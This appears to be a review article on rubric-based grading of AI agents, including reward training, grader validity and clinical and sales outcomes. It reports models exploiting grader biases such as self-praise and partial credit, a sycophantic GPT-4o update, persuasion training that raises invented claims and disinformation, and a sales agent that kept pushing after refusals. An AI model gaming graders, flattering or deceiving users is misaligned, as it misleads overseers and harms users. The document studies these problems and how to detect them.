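| 10 | 10% | 88 | 83 |
| 30 | 26% | 92 | 76 |
| 100 | 63% | 96 | 58 |

Choosing from ten drafts improves the notes. With 100 drafts, at least one is usually faulty, and the grader always picks a faulty draft when there is one. Someone looking only at the scores would think that generating more drafts keeps helping.

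The three loops put different amounts of pressure on a grader. At run time, an agent might revise a note once or twice. In development, software may try dozens of versions of the agent's instructions and keep the highest-scoring one for all future notes. In training, the model makes many thousands of attempts, and each high score makes similar answers more likely.

### Revising a draft at run time

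*Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems* (Chen, Maiga et al., 2026) tested a single round of revision on 254 HealthBench questions. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each question. A larger model compared the answer with a rubric and listed edits, such as adding a warning about a drug interaction, and the small model made only those edits. Another model scored both versions against the criteria physicians wrote for HealthBench.

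| Guidance for the revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own critique, with no rubric | 59.0 | 64.4 |
| Rubric written by GPT-4o | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| Rubric based on a search of medical sources | 59.0 | 68.2 |
| Physicians' rubric | 58.9 | 74.1 |

The search-based rubric raised the score by 9.2 points, which the researchers report as 9.2%. Several model calls produced the rubric by searching trusted medical sites, extracting the relevant facts, working out what the user wanted and checking the draft for gaps. This took about 43 seconds per question, which would probably be acceptable in a clinic.

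The gain is fairly convincing because the rubric that guided the revision was separate from the criteria that scored it. In the last row, the physicians' rubric was used for both, so 74.1 is best read as an upper limit. A stronger model would probably leave fewer gaps in its first answer and gain less from revision.

People can also revise their own work in response to a grader. In *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), 48 students improved short argumentative essays that started at about 60 out of 100. One group received a score and general comments from GPT-4.1. Another also saw a rubric with a score for each criterion. The third used iRULER, which let them click on a score to see the reason for it, or on a higher level to see edits that would raise the essay to that level. All the students could revise until they were satisfied.

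Essays gained 16.2 points on the rubric score with general comments, 23.8 with the rubric and 30.8 with iRULER. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant on that score, but it was when GPT-4.1 scored the essays without a rubric. The students' unaided revisions also improved more after using iRULER than after receiving general comments, so the students may have learned something they could use elsewhere.

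The same model and rubric provided the feedback and measured the result, so students could have been learning to raise their scores without writing better. As a check, two English tutors scored 96 of the essays without knowing which feedback the writers had received. Their scores agreed closely with the rubric scores, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though agreement on content was only 0.53.

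This is good evidence that the grader could tell better essays from worse ones. But the sample included essays that students had revised without help, and agreement is easier when quality varies widely. Bai and colleagues report how well the tutors agreed with the model, but not how much each group improved by the tutors' scores, so the size of iRULER's advantage is known only from the model's scores. One student complained that the suggested text kept getting longer without adding content, a fault that graders often miss.

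### Searching for better instructions

In the development loop, software can rewrite the agent's instructions, which is called automatic prompt optimisation. The software runs the agent on a fixed set of cases, then gives the scores and the grader's reasons to a language model, which proposes new instructions. It reruns the cases with the new instructions, keeps the better version and repeats.

*MedAgentBench v2* used a similar loop with code as the grader, and its agent partly learned the benchmark's conventions.

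A search against a model grader can also select for the grader's preferences. Some graders in Soumik's tests favoured headings and bullet points. An optimiser using one of those graders would probably keep an instruction to add them, whether or not doctors found the notes easier to read.

Trying many versions on the same sixty consultations also tends to select one that scored well by luck, as trying many grader prompts does. The clinic can detect this by testing the winner on consultations that the optimiser never used. That test won't reveal a bias towards headings, because the grader will have the same bias on the new consultations, so doctors also need to compare some of the old and new notes themselves.

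### Training on rubric scores

The simplest way to train a model towards a rubric is to show it answers that score well on that rubric. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ClinAlign* with 3,000 HealthBench questions. GPT-5.1, given the rubric, wrote three answers to each question, and a smaller model learned to imitate them. The smaller model's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other questions showed no lasting improvement.

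Reinforcement learning instead lets the model try its own answers and learn from their scores. A common algorithm is GRPO, which has the model write a group of answers to each prompt, often 8 or 16, and compares them:

Advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

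*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to medicine and science. For each prompt, a model turned a reference answer into a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The paper tested two ways of turning the rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, GPT-4o-mini judged each criterion separately and code took a weighted average. In implicit aggregation, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave the response one mark from 1 to 10.

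Implicit aggregation did best overall. On HealthBench, models trained with it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a 1-to-10 rating with no rubric. Fixed weights make it easier to see why an answer scored badly, but Gunjal and colleagues found them brittle. Using a single list of general criteria for every prompt did worse.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on part of HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 other conversations. The rubric rows use implicit aggregation:

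| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the gain over a plain mark seems to come from the reference answer, which added nearly eight points on its own. A rubric based on that answer added about four more.

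In the main comparisons, GPT-4o-mini both provided the reward and graded the finished models, so some of the gain could come from learning to match that model's scoring preferences. The method also improved accuracy on multiple-choice science questions by up to 7% in relative terms. The grader's preferences are unlikely to explain that improvement, because those questions have known answers.

A later study addresses how to give a model useful feedback when experts have little time. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score, because every advantage is then zero. If the model has a 10% chance of success on a prompt and the reward is pass or fail, all eight answers in a group will fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

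In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) therefore used a dense reward, which gives partial credit. They trained a model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and their explanations became a rubric with four weighted criteria. Before training, the researchers checked that a model using the rubric ranked rewrites as the experts did. The reward combined the rubric score with a score that code calculated from the search results.

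With the dense reward, 44% of groups contained different scores, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward. The share of questions with a useful document in the top three results improved by up to 6%. Bansal and colleagues, who work at the investment company Vanguard, present the method as a solution for fields like finance, where code can't check the answer. But they tested it on a public set of questions with known answers, which the code used to calculate its part of the reward. The experiment is good evidence for giving partial credit, but much weaker evidence that 100 expert grades are enough where no answer key exists.

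### What models learn from a flawed grader

Training can fail because a rubric no longer distinguishes between the model's best answers. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why these distinctions matter so much. The usual training objective rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The model that best meets this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(score ÷ β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. With scores from 0 to 1 and a β of 0.1, the factor for an answer that scores 1 is about 148 times the factor for an answer that scores 0.5.

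Mistakes about the highest-scoring answers therefore reduce quality the most. In the researchers' calculations, a grader that ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly did almost as well as a perfect grader once training had moved the model a moderate distance from its starting point. When the grader ranked the top answers in reverse order, quality collapsed as training continued.

GPT-4.1's initial rubrics were weakest on answers from the stronger model. They picked the answer that GPT-4.1 preferred as a judge in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model, but in only 40.3% of pairs from the stronger one. The researchers counted ties as wrong, so the low figure probably reflects many pairs in which both answers met the same criteria.

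Researchers improved a rubric by showing a model two of the best answers and asking what separated them. In one case about a patient with serious symptoms, this added a requirement that the answer say the patient needed urgent imaging. After several rounds with strong answers, accuracy on the harder pairs rose to 49.2%. Models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and declined on both health and finance questions. The decline came much later for models trained on rubrics refined with strong and varied answers.

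A grader can also misapply a good criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, not used in training, then checked the results.

Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the training grader were rejected by the whole panel. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine, so most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the share in medicine stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training.

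GPT-4o-mini was also the grader in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The earlier gains may well be real, since HealthBench scores rose before they fell, but it is risky to assume longer training would have increased them.

Training exploited ordinary grading mistakes. In about a third of cases, a criterion had several parts and the grader accepted an answer that met only some of them. For example, a note might give a new dose without the reason for the change and still pass "states the new dose and why it changed". In other cases, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for a related idea in place of the required one. Splitting compound criteria should reduce the first problem.

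A stronger grader couldn't correct for what the rubrics left out. Judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger grader, but judges without it still preferred the original model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that they did so on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that they were also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Many criteria rewarded an answer for mentioning something, so a model could raise its score by making more claims, including wrong ones.

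### Planting a bias to see whether a model finds it

Real graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell what a model has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by adding known biases to a grader. Their system, CHERRL, calculates the reward as follows:

Reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

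The bonus was 1 if the answer had a chosen feature and 0 if it didn't. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers tested each on medical questions and on general instructions, giving eight training runs.

The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. It began using the words or blessings after 68 to 116 steps, but began praising itself only after 460 steps on medical questions and 478 on general instructions. Before the exploitation began, self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, so training towards good answers initially discouraged it. This is a plausible explanation for the delay, but it rests on only six runs.

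Exploiting a bias could undo the benefit of training. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training raised this to 47.4 without a planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus. A bonus of 0.5 is large, and real biases may be weaker, but the experiment shows that a small model can find a bias without anyone pointing it out.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

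The graders here were people, so replacing a model grader with human ratings doesn't remove the problem. A user can like an answer that is bad for them. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings alone contributed.

### Defences and the evidence for them

A more accurate grader helps, as the comparison between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B shows, but it costs more and didn't eliminate false progress. Developers therefore also need ways to notice when scores and quality diverge.

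*Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the model's answers every 20 training steps with both the training grader and a stronger model from another family that isn't used in training. If the second grader is just stricter, the gap between their scores should stay about the same. A widening gap suggests the model is learning to score well with the training grader in particular.

Results from Mahmoud and colleagues are good evidence that a second grader can reveal reward hacking, since a separate benchmark showed the same decline. But a second grader can share the first's weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which training against graders that reasoned before scoring produced answers that also fooled the outside grader. A second grader that uses the same rubric will miss the same omissions, so developers should also ask for an overall judgement without the rubric.

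Software can look for changes in the answers themselves. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers in the training logs, proposes a shortcut the model may have learned, and searches for when it began. The agent had no access to which part of a score came from the bonus the researchers had planted. In all six runs where the model exploited a bias, the best version of the agent placed the start within six steps of the researchers' own range. Each run had one planted bias, so several overlapping ones might be harder to detect. All six runs contained reward hacking, so they don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

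If quality peaks at step 200, the developers can stop early by keeping the model from that step. The peak is hard to locate, though, because the training grader's scores were highest at or near the end of every run in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues.

The researchers found a signal that needs no second grader. At each check, the model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak grader, it stopped rising partway through training. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

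That is promising evidence, though four runs are few and 100 steps is a wide margin when the peak comes at step 200. The signal also depends on the rubric, so it can't detect harmful omissions from the rubric itself. Stopping early limits the damage from a weak grader but doesn't provide the gains that a better one would allow. On HealthBench, the best model trained with the weak grader scored 0.293, and the best trained with the strong grader scored 0.316.

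*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the grading criteria while training an agent that searches for information and writes long answers with citations. At each step, a model reads several of the agent's answers to the same question and proposes new criteria. Some reward useful information that an answer has found, and others penalise bad habits. For instance, if the agent starts copying whole passages from its sources to improve its citation score, a new criterion can penalise copying.

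The system scores the answers on these criteria, removes any that give every answer the same score and keeps those whose scores vary most. This saves grading time, but it can discard an important criterion that every answer fails. If none of the agent's notes recorded allergies, the system would drop the allergy criterion from this list. *DR Tulu* also keeps a permanent set of criteria for each question, where a clinic would need to put its mandatory ones.

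Reinforcement learning raised the agent's HealthBench score from 38.1 to 52.8, but this before-and-after comparison can't show how much the changing criteria contributed or whether they reduced reward hacking. *Chasing the Tail* provides better evidence for improving criteria. Its refined rubrics delayed the decline, although the researchers refined them before training began.

**Expert audit.** Experts can check the criteria before training or read the agent's answers during it. Lyu and colleagues had physicians check the criteria before training. GPT-5.1 drafted rubrics for 7,034 medical questions, one physician suggested corrections, and a second had to approve them. The work took 111 physicians 632 hours, or about five minutes per rubric, and cost $15,173. Training on these examples raised a small model's score on the hardest HealthBench questions from 5.2% to 22.9%. This again compares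 a model before and after training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the physicians' review.

The case for regular human audits during training is strong, but it rests more on reasoning than on experiments, because the studies above used models for their regular checks. In nearly all of the CHERRL runs where the model found a shortcut, the share of answers using it rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. If 40% of notes contained the same odd phrase, a doctor who read 20 of them would find about eight examples. At ten minutes a note, reading 20 notes at each of ten points in training would take about 33 hours.

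Such small samples would miss rare errors, and an audit helps only if someone acts on it. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its other evaluations looked good and the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

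## Whether good scores predict good outcomes

A grader can closely match doctors' verdicts on notes even when nobody knows whether the notes it scores highly help patients. Criterion validity is how well a score predicts a real-world outcome that matters, such as recovery or a sale. Agreement with experts doesn't measure this, because experts judge the work itself and can be wrong about its effects.

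If the clinic's doctors all like notes with a full family history and the grader rewards it, the grader will agree closely with the doctors. But including the history won't help patients if the doctors who treat them next never read it.

The simplest test of criterion validity is whether outputs with high scores had better results. Developers usually want to know whether changing the agent to raise its scores will improve the results, which is harder to determine.

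### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced this problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the results patients care about. They can measure a drug's effect on blood pressure in weeks, but measuring its effect on strokes takes years and thousands of patients.

In the 1980s, suppressing irregular heartbeats proved to be a bad surrogate for survival after a heart attack. Patients who had frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Patients who took encainide or flecainide died more than twice as often as those who took a placebo.

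Irregular heartbeats predicted death, but suppressing them with these drugs didn't prevent it. A rubric can fail in the same way. Careful doctors may both write fuller notes and examine patients more thoroughly, so patients with fuller notes would tend to recover better. But an agent that writes fuller notes doesn't make the examination more thorough.

Some surrogate measures do predict real outcomes. For example, many trials have confirmed that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. But each surrogate needs its own evidence, and few rubrics for AI agents have any.

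### A sales rubric tested against purchases

*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an LLM judge's scores predict purchases on a Chinese matchmaking platform, where parents seek partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations between parents and human sales consultants from 1 to 5 on each of seven dimensions. According to company records, 25 of the conversations led to a purchase.

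| Dimension | Weight in the total | Correlation with purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Need elicitation (finding out what the family wants) | 20% | 0.368 |
| Pacing (judging when to press on and when to wait) | 20% | 0.354 |
| Empathy | 20% | 0.178 |
| Product accuracy | 10% | 0.156 |
| Handling objections | 15% | 0.143 |
| Brand consistency | 5% | 0.138 |
| Memory of the conversation | 10% | 0.018 |
| Weighted total | 100% | 0.272 |

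Only need elicitation and pacing had a statistically significant link with purchases after the researchers corrected for testing seven dimensions. A conversation that led to a purchase would score higher on need elicitation than one that didn't about 70% of the time. For memory, the figure would be close to 50%.

The total score predicted purchases less well than its two best dimensions did because it also included dimensions with little connection to purchases. The dimensions were weighted roughly equally, and weighting them exactly equally gave a correlation of 0.230.

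Raising the weight of pacing to 40% and dropping memory increased the correlation to 0.351, still no better than need elicitation or pacing alone. The researchers had based these weights on a pilot of 14 conversations, so they didn't simply fit them to the 60. But they did compare six sets of weights on the 60, and they accept that some circularity remains.

In a stricter check, they repeatedly chose weights using 45 of the conversations and tested them on the other 15. The average correlation was 0.294, compared with 0.179 for equal weights. The results varied widely between the four test groups, and equal weights did better in one.

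Sixty conversations are too few to tell most of these correlations apart. The 95% interval for the total score's correlation runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.49, which includes the correlations for its two best dimensions. The sample also had a far higher share of purchases than the platform as a whole, which had 319 verified purchases in 59,316 conversations. If the gap in scores between buyers and non-buyers stayed the same, need elicitation's correlation across all conversations would be about 0.05. The figures are much more useful for comparing dimensions than for predicting who will buy.

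The direction of cause is also uncertain. A parent who already wants to buy gives the consultant no refusals to push past, so the pacing looks good. Chen and colleagues adjusted for the length of the conversation, and each extra point for pacing was still associated with about three times the odds of a purchase. But they couldn't adjust for how keen the parents were at the start.

The 60 conversations were all with human consultants, so the weights may not suit the platform's AI agent. In the pilot, the agent's ten conversations scored slightly higher on average than five human ones (2.62 against 2.47), but none of the agent's led to a purchase. That comparison was unfair, because the researchers had picked the human conversations from completed sales. The agent scored lowest for pacing, and in six of its ten conversations it kept selling after at least three refusals. It scored highest for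 memory, so giving memory more weight would have raised its overall score.

A purchase is also an imperfect measure of success. Half of the successful human conversations the researchers examined showed a loss of trust after the sale, and some buyers were elderly parents who had paid on impulse late at night. A rubric fitted to purchases could reward sales that customers later regret.

### Better notes and treatment failure in Kenya

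Healthcare has better evidence, because researchers can randomly assign clinicians to work with or without an AI tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial of this kind in 16 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care, used the clinics' record system with or without AI Consult. This tool ran on GPT-4o and gave advice on diagnosis and treatment as the officer filled in the record.

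The researchers randomised 103 officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

The experts' ratings were good. A panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that the tool had issued with its most serious warning, and judged 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Experts also compared 2,000 records from the two groups. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high.

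Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Patients were unevenly spread across clinics and officers. Adjusted for this, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The tool might have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused up to one.

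This doesn't show that the experts' ratings were wrong. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, which made a modest benefit hard to detect. The officers followed the tool's advice fully in only 19.5% of the reviewed cases and ignored it in 23.2%, so even good advice had less chance to help patients. Penda already audited its officers' work, so there may have been less room for improvement than elsewhere.

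The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, though the ratings might have led someone to expect one. Several measures of care between the note and the outcome also didn't clearly improve, including correct antibiotic use and new diagnoses of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

### The same care plans judged on paper and in the clinic

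The Kenyan experts judged treatment plans from written records. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested whether doctors who had met the patients would reach the same verdict. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined patients and drafted care plans, which they could revise after receiving feedback from a language model. A doctor on site examined and treated the same patients, then rated both versions without being told which was which.

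The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, and they changed their prescriptions for 54%.

The doctors on site saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered this by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Missing medications fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but the number of tests the doctors considered useless rose by about a quarter.

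For 59 patients, academic doctors also rated the plans from the written notes. The table shows how the plans changed after the feedback, in percentage points:

| Rating | Academic doctors, from notes | Doctors on site |
|---|---|---|
| Plan contains an error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Risk of short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Risk of long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| Less harmful than the other version | +25.4 | −7.1 |

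All the academic doctors' changes were statistically significant, but none of the on-site doctors' were. The contrast is less certain than this suggests, because there were only 59 patients and the two groups' estimates for long-term harm are close. The researchers had also chosen patients whose original plans the on-site doctors had rated as especially harmful, or whose ratings had changed a lot. The last row is the best evidence of a real disagreement, because the two groups preferred different versions.

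Much of the difference seems to have come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The feedback often led to more treatment, which the academic doctors expected to help more than the on-site doctors did. The academic doctors had more training and may have been right about the long-term risks, but the on-site doctors had talked to the patients and may have known that the patients were unlikely to keep taking the drugs.

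Laboratory tests gave evidence that didn't depend on either group's opinion. The feedback led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infections, but only one of each was positive. It also led them to skip 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. Treatment errors for the three conditions did not fall significantly.

The study has no patient outcomes, because the on-site doctors treated everyone and nobody used the health workers' plans. It does show how a review of notes can mislead, since a note can be consistent and still miss the diagnosis if the health worker never asked about a symptom. A model grader that reads only the note has the same limitation.

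More complete information helped only a little in this study. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the on-site doctor's record of the symptoms, its advice on laboratory tests moved closer to that doctor's decisions, but its advice on prescriptions barely changed.

### Clicks and sales as targets

Content agents seem to have an advantage here, because clicks and sales are real outcomes and arrive quickly. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to rewrite advertisements. Advertisers had often run several texts with the same image and audience, so the researchers could see which text attracted more clicks. They trained a reward model on pairs of these texts, then used its scores to train the writing model.

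In a ten-week trial, Meta randomly gave about 35,000 advertisers either this model or an earlier one that imitated good advertisements. The new model's click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click, was 6.7% higher in relative terms. That is strong evidence that training on clicks produces more clicks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks stand in for purchases, which are too rare and noisy to train on easily. Their claim that the model substantially improved advertisers' return on investment therefore depends on what people did after clicking.

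Clicks can be a bad target because people click before they know what they will get. Suppose the newsletter agent writes the subject line "Your licence may be at risk". Members whose licences are safe will click too, and a system trained on clicks will learn to write more subject lines like it. The harm shows up months later, when members stop opening the newsletter or don't renew.

Clickbait is hard to forbid with a simple rule. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) argues that it differs from a good headline only in degree, because it takes legitimate ways of attracting readers too far.

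*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training models to win over an audience makes them less honest. Two small open models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The model then trained on the winning version. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

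GPT-4o checked the messages for problems such as false claims about a product. These are some of the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
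| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

According to the paper's abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training runs. Misrepresentation rose 5.7% in the run with the 6.3-point gain. The 14.0% rise is in the first row of the table, where the number of misleading pitches went from about 23 to about 27 out of 1,024, a difference that could easily be chance.

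The result for Qwen on social media is much stronger. Posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to about 49 out of 1,024, an increase of 188.6%. But the same training made Llama's posts more accurate. When the researchers described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but election disinformation did not.

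The gain in persuasion carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou tested. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), but they only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. A real customer who received a phone case in the wrong material could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that such penalties for invented details might reduce the problem.

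Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect with reinforcement learning. Their models played the prosecutor in historical London trials and had to persuade a simulated juror. The models were given a fixed list of evidence to use, which made invented claims easier to identify. The reward was the change in the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. With a sceptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six after 100 training steps.

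The models often failed to recognise their own false claims when asked about them, so some of the invention was apparently not deliberate. Training taught the models to recognise such claims, but they kept making them up.

Penalising forbidden tactics worked better. It cut their use by more than half, but the models' persuasiveness then rose by only about a quarter. The same model played the juror and identified the forbidden tactics, so its blind spots could have affected both the reward and the results.

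*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no clear change in deception after 50 training steps with a similar method. This was less training than Wei and colleagues used, so the result doesn't contradict theirs, but it suggests that deception may not appear quickly in every setting. Together, the studies are good evidence that rewarding persuasion can make models less truthful, though they don't establish how large the effect would be with real customers.

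Simulated audiences respond immediately, but they may be a poor substitute for real readers. *LOLA* (2024) compared models' predictions with 17,618 real headline experiments and concluded that prompting a model could not replace the experiments. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) also warns against trusting simulated readers. It trained models on real clicks instead, but notes that these models predict clicks, not benefit to the reader, and that someone could use them to write clickbait.

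### How far outcomes can settle the matter

There is still a good case for treating outcomes as the final test of quality. Experts may never agree on whether shorter notes are better, but a trial can show whether patients do better with them. Measuring outcomes can also show that something every expert values makes no difference, which neither another panel of experts nor a better grader can show.

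An agent may have changed by the time its outcomes are known. The Kenyan trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and newer models had replaced it by the time the results appeared in 2026. The researchers describe their results as a snapshot. A clinic that changes its agent every month would rarely have outcome data for the version it is using.

The clinic's own records can also mislead. Sicker patients tend to have longer notes and worse recoveries, so long notes might look harmful. Randomly assigning patients to two versions of the agent removes this problem. The trial then shows which version works better as a whole, though not which criterion made the difference.

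Serious outcomes are often so rare that detecting an improvement takes a very large trial. Suppose treatment fails for 2.0% of the clinic's patients, and better notes would reduce this to 1.5%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would need about 10,800 patients in each group, or more if the clinic randomised doctors instead of patients. Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer still, and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in them would take more than 100,000 patients.

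Finally, people can be hurt while developers wait for outcome data. Developers shouldn't need to count allergic reactions before requiring the agent to record allergies. Doctors already know why recording them matters, and a trial that left allergies out of half the notes would be unethical.

Developers should therefore use outcomes to choose between options already judged acceptable, such as two lengths of note or two safe styles of subject line, but not to decide whether the agent may omit an allergy or mislead a reader. When choosing between acceptable options, the clinic can also use results that arrive sooner, such as how often the next doctor has to phone for missing information or how often a pharmacist queries a prescription. These are also surrogates, but they are closer to patient outcomes than a rubric score is.

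### Using outcomes to revise a rubric

Outcome data can suggest changes to a rubric, but the right change depends on why a criterion is there and how much the outputs vary on it:

| Finding | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Outputs vary on a criterion, but it has no link with the outcome in a large sample | Lower its weight, if improving that outcome was its only purpose |
| Almost every output meets the criterion | Keep it, because the data can't show what happens when outputs fail it |
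| Outputs that meet the criterion have better outcomes | Improve the agent on that criterion and run a randomised test |
| Misleading outputs sell more | Keep the rule against misleading people |
| Many high-scoring outputs have bad outcomes | Read them and look for a missing criterion |

The second row is easy to get wrong because a program that set weights from outcomes alone would drop the allergy criterion once every note met it. *DR Tulu* similarly drops criteria that give every answer the same score.

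Outcomes are also poor labels for individual outputs. A patient can recover despite a dangerous note, or get worse after an excellent one. If the clinic labelled each note good or bad according to the patient's recovery, the grader would mostly learn to recognise which patients were sick. Outcomes are informative about note quality only across many patients, preferably with random assignment.

Chen and colleagues used their results to rewrite the matchmaking agent's instructions, for example by limiting how far it could push a sale before the parent showed signs of trust. The version they approved scored 2.70 on pacing, up from 2.56. They haven't shown that this led to more purchases, and they call for a randomised test with purchases as the outcome. Such a test should also count refunds.

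## Is building the evaluator most of the work?

The best-known estimate of how much work evaluation takes comes from Husain and Shankar's online guide. In *How much of my development budget should I allocate to evals?* (2025), they report spending 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in the projects they had worked on. This estimate is the main support for the broader claim that building the evaluator is most of the engineering work on an agent whose output no compiler or test suite can check.

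The estimate is the judgment of two experienced practitioners, not the result of a time-use study, and they don't list the projects or give the hours behind the percentages. They teach a paid course on evaluation, and Husain works as a consultant, so their clients probably had more trouble with evaluation than most companies do. Willison (2025) quoted the figure on 3 July 2025 in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*. The guide still gave the same range in September 2026, although by then it advised developers to let a coding agent do part of the reading.

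The share also depends on what counts as evaluation. Husain and Shankar compare evaluation to debugging, and say that most of the effort goes into understanding failures rather than building automatic checks. Suppose a developer spends a 40-hour week on the newsletter agent: 16 hours reading traces, 6 labelling issues, 4 writing a model grader and 14 fixing bugs and adding features. Their definition includes the first three tasks, which took 26 hours, or 65% of the week. Counting only the grader and its labels gives 10 hours, or 25%. The 60–80% estimate uses the broader definition, although "building the evaluator" sounds like the narrower one.

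### A few days or a few hundred hours

Shankar described a much lighter workload in *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders* (2025), an episode of Lenny's Podcast. Shankar said it takes three to four days to do the first rounds of error analysis, do a lot of labelling and build a few model graders. Shankar called this a "one-time cost", with perhaps 30 minutes of work a week afterwards.

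If three to four days were 60–80% of a project, the whole project would take four to seven days. Most commercial agents presumably take longer, so the two figures must measure different things. The interview figure seems to cover only the setup, while the percentage includes all the reading developers do as they change the agent.

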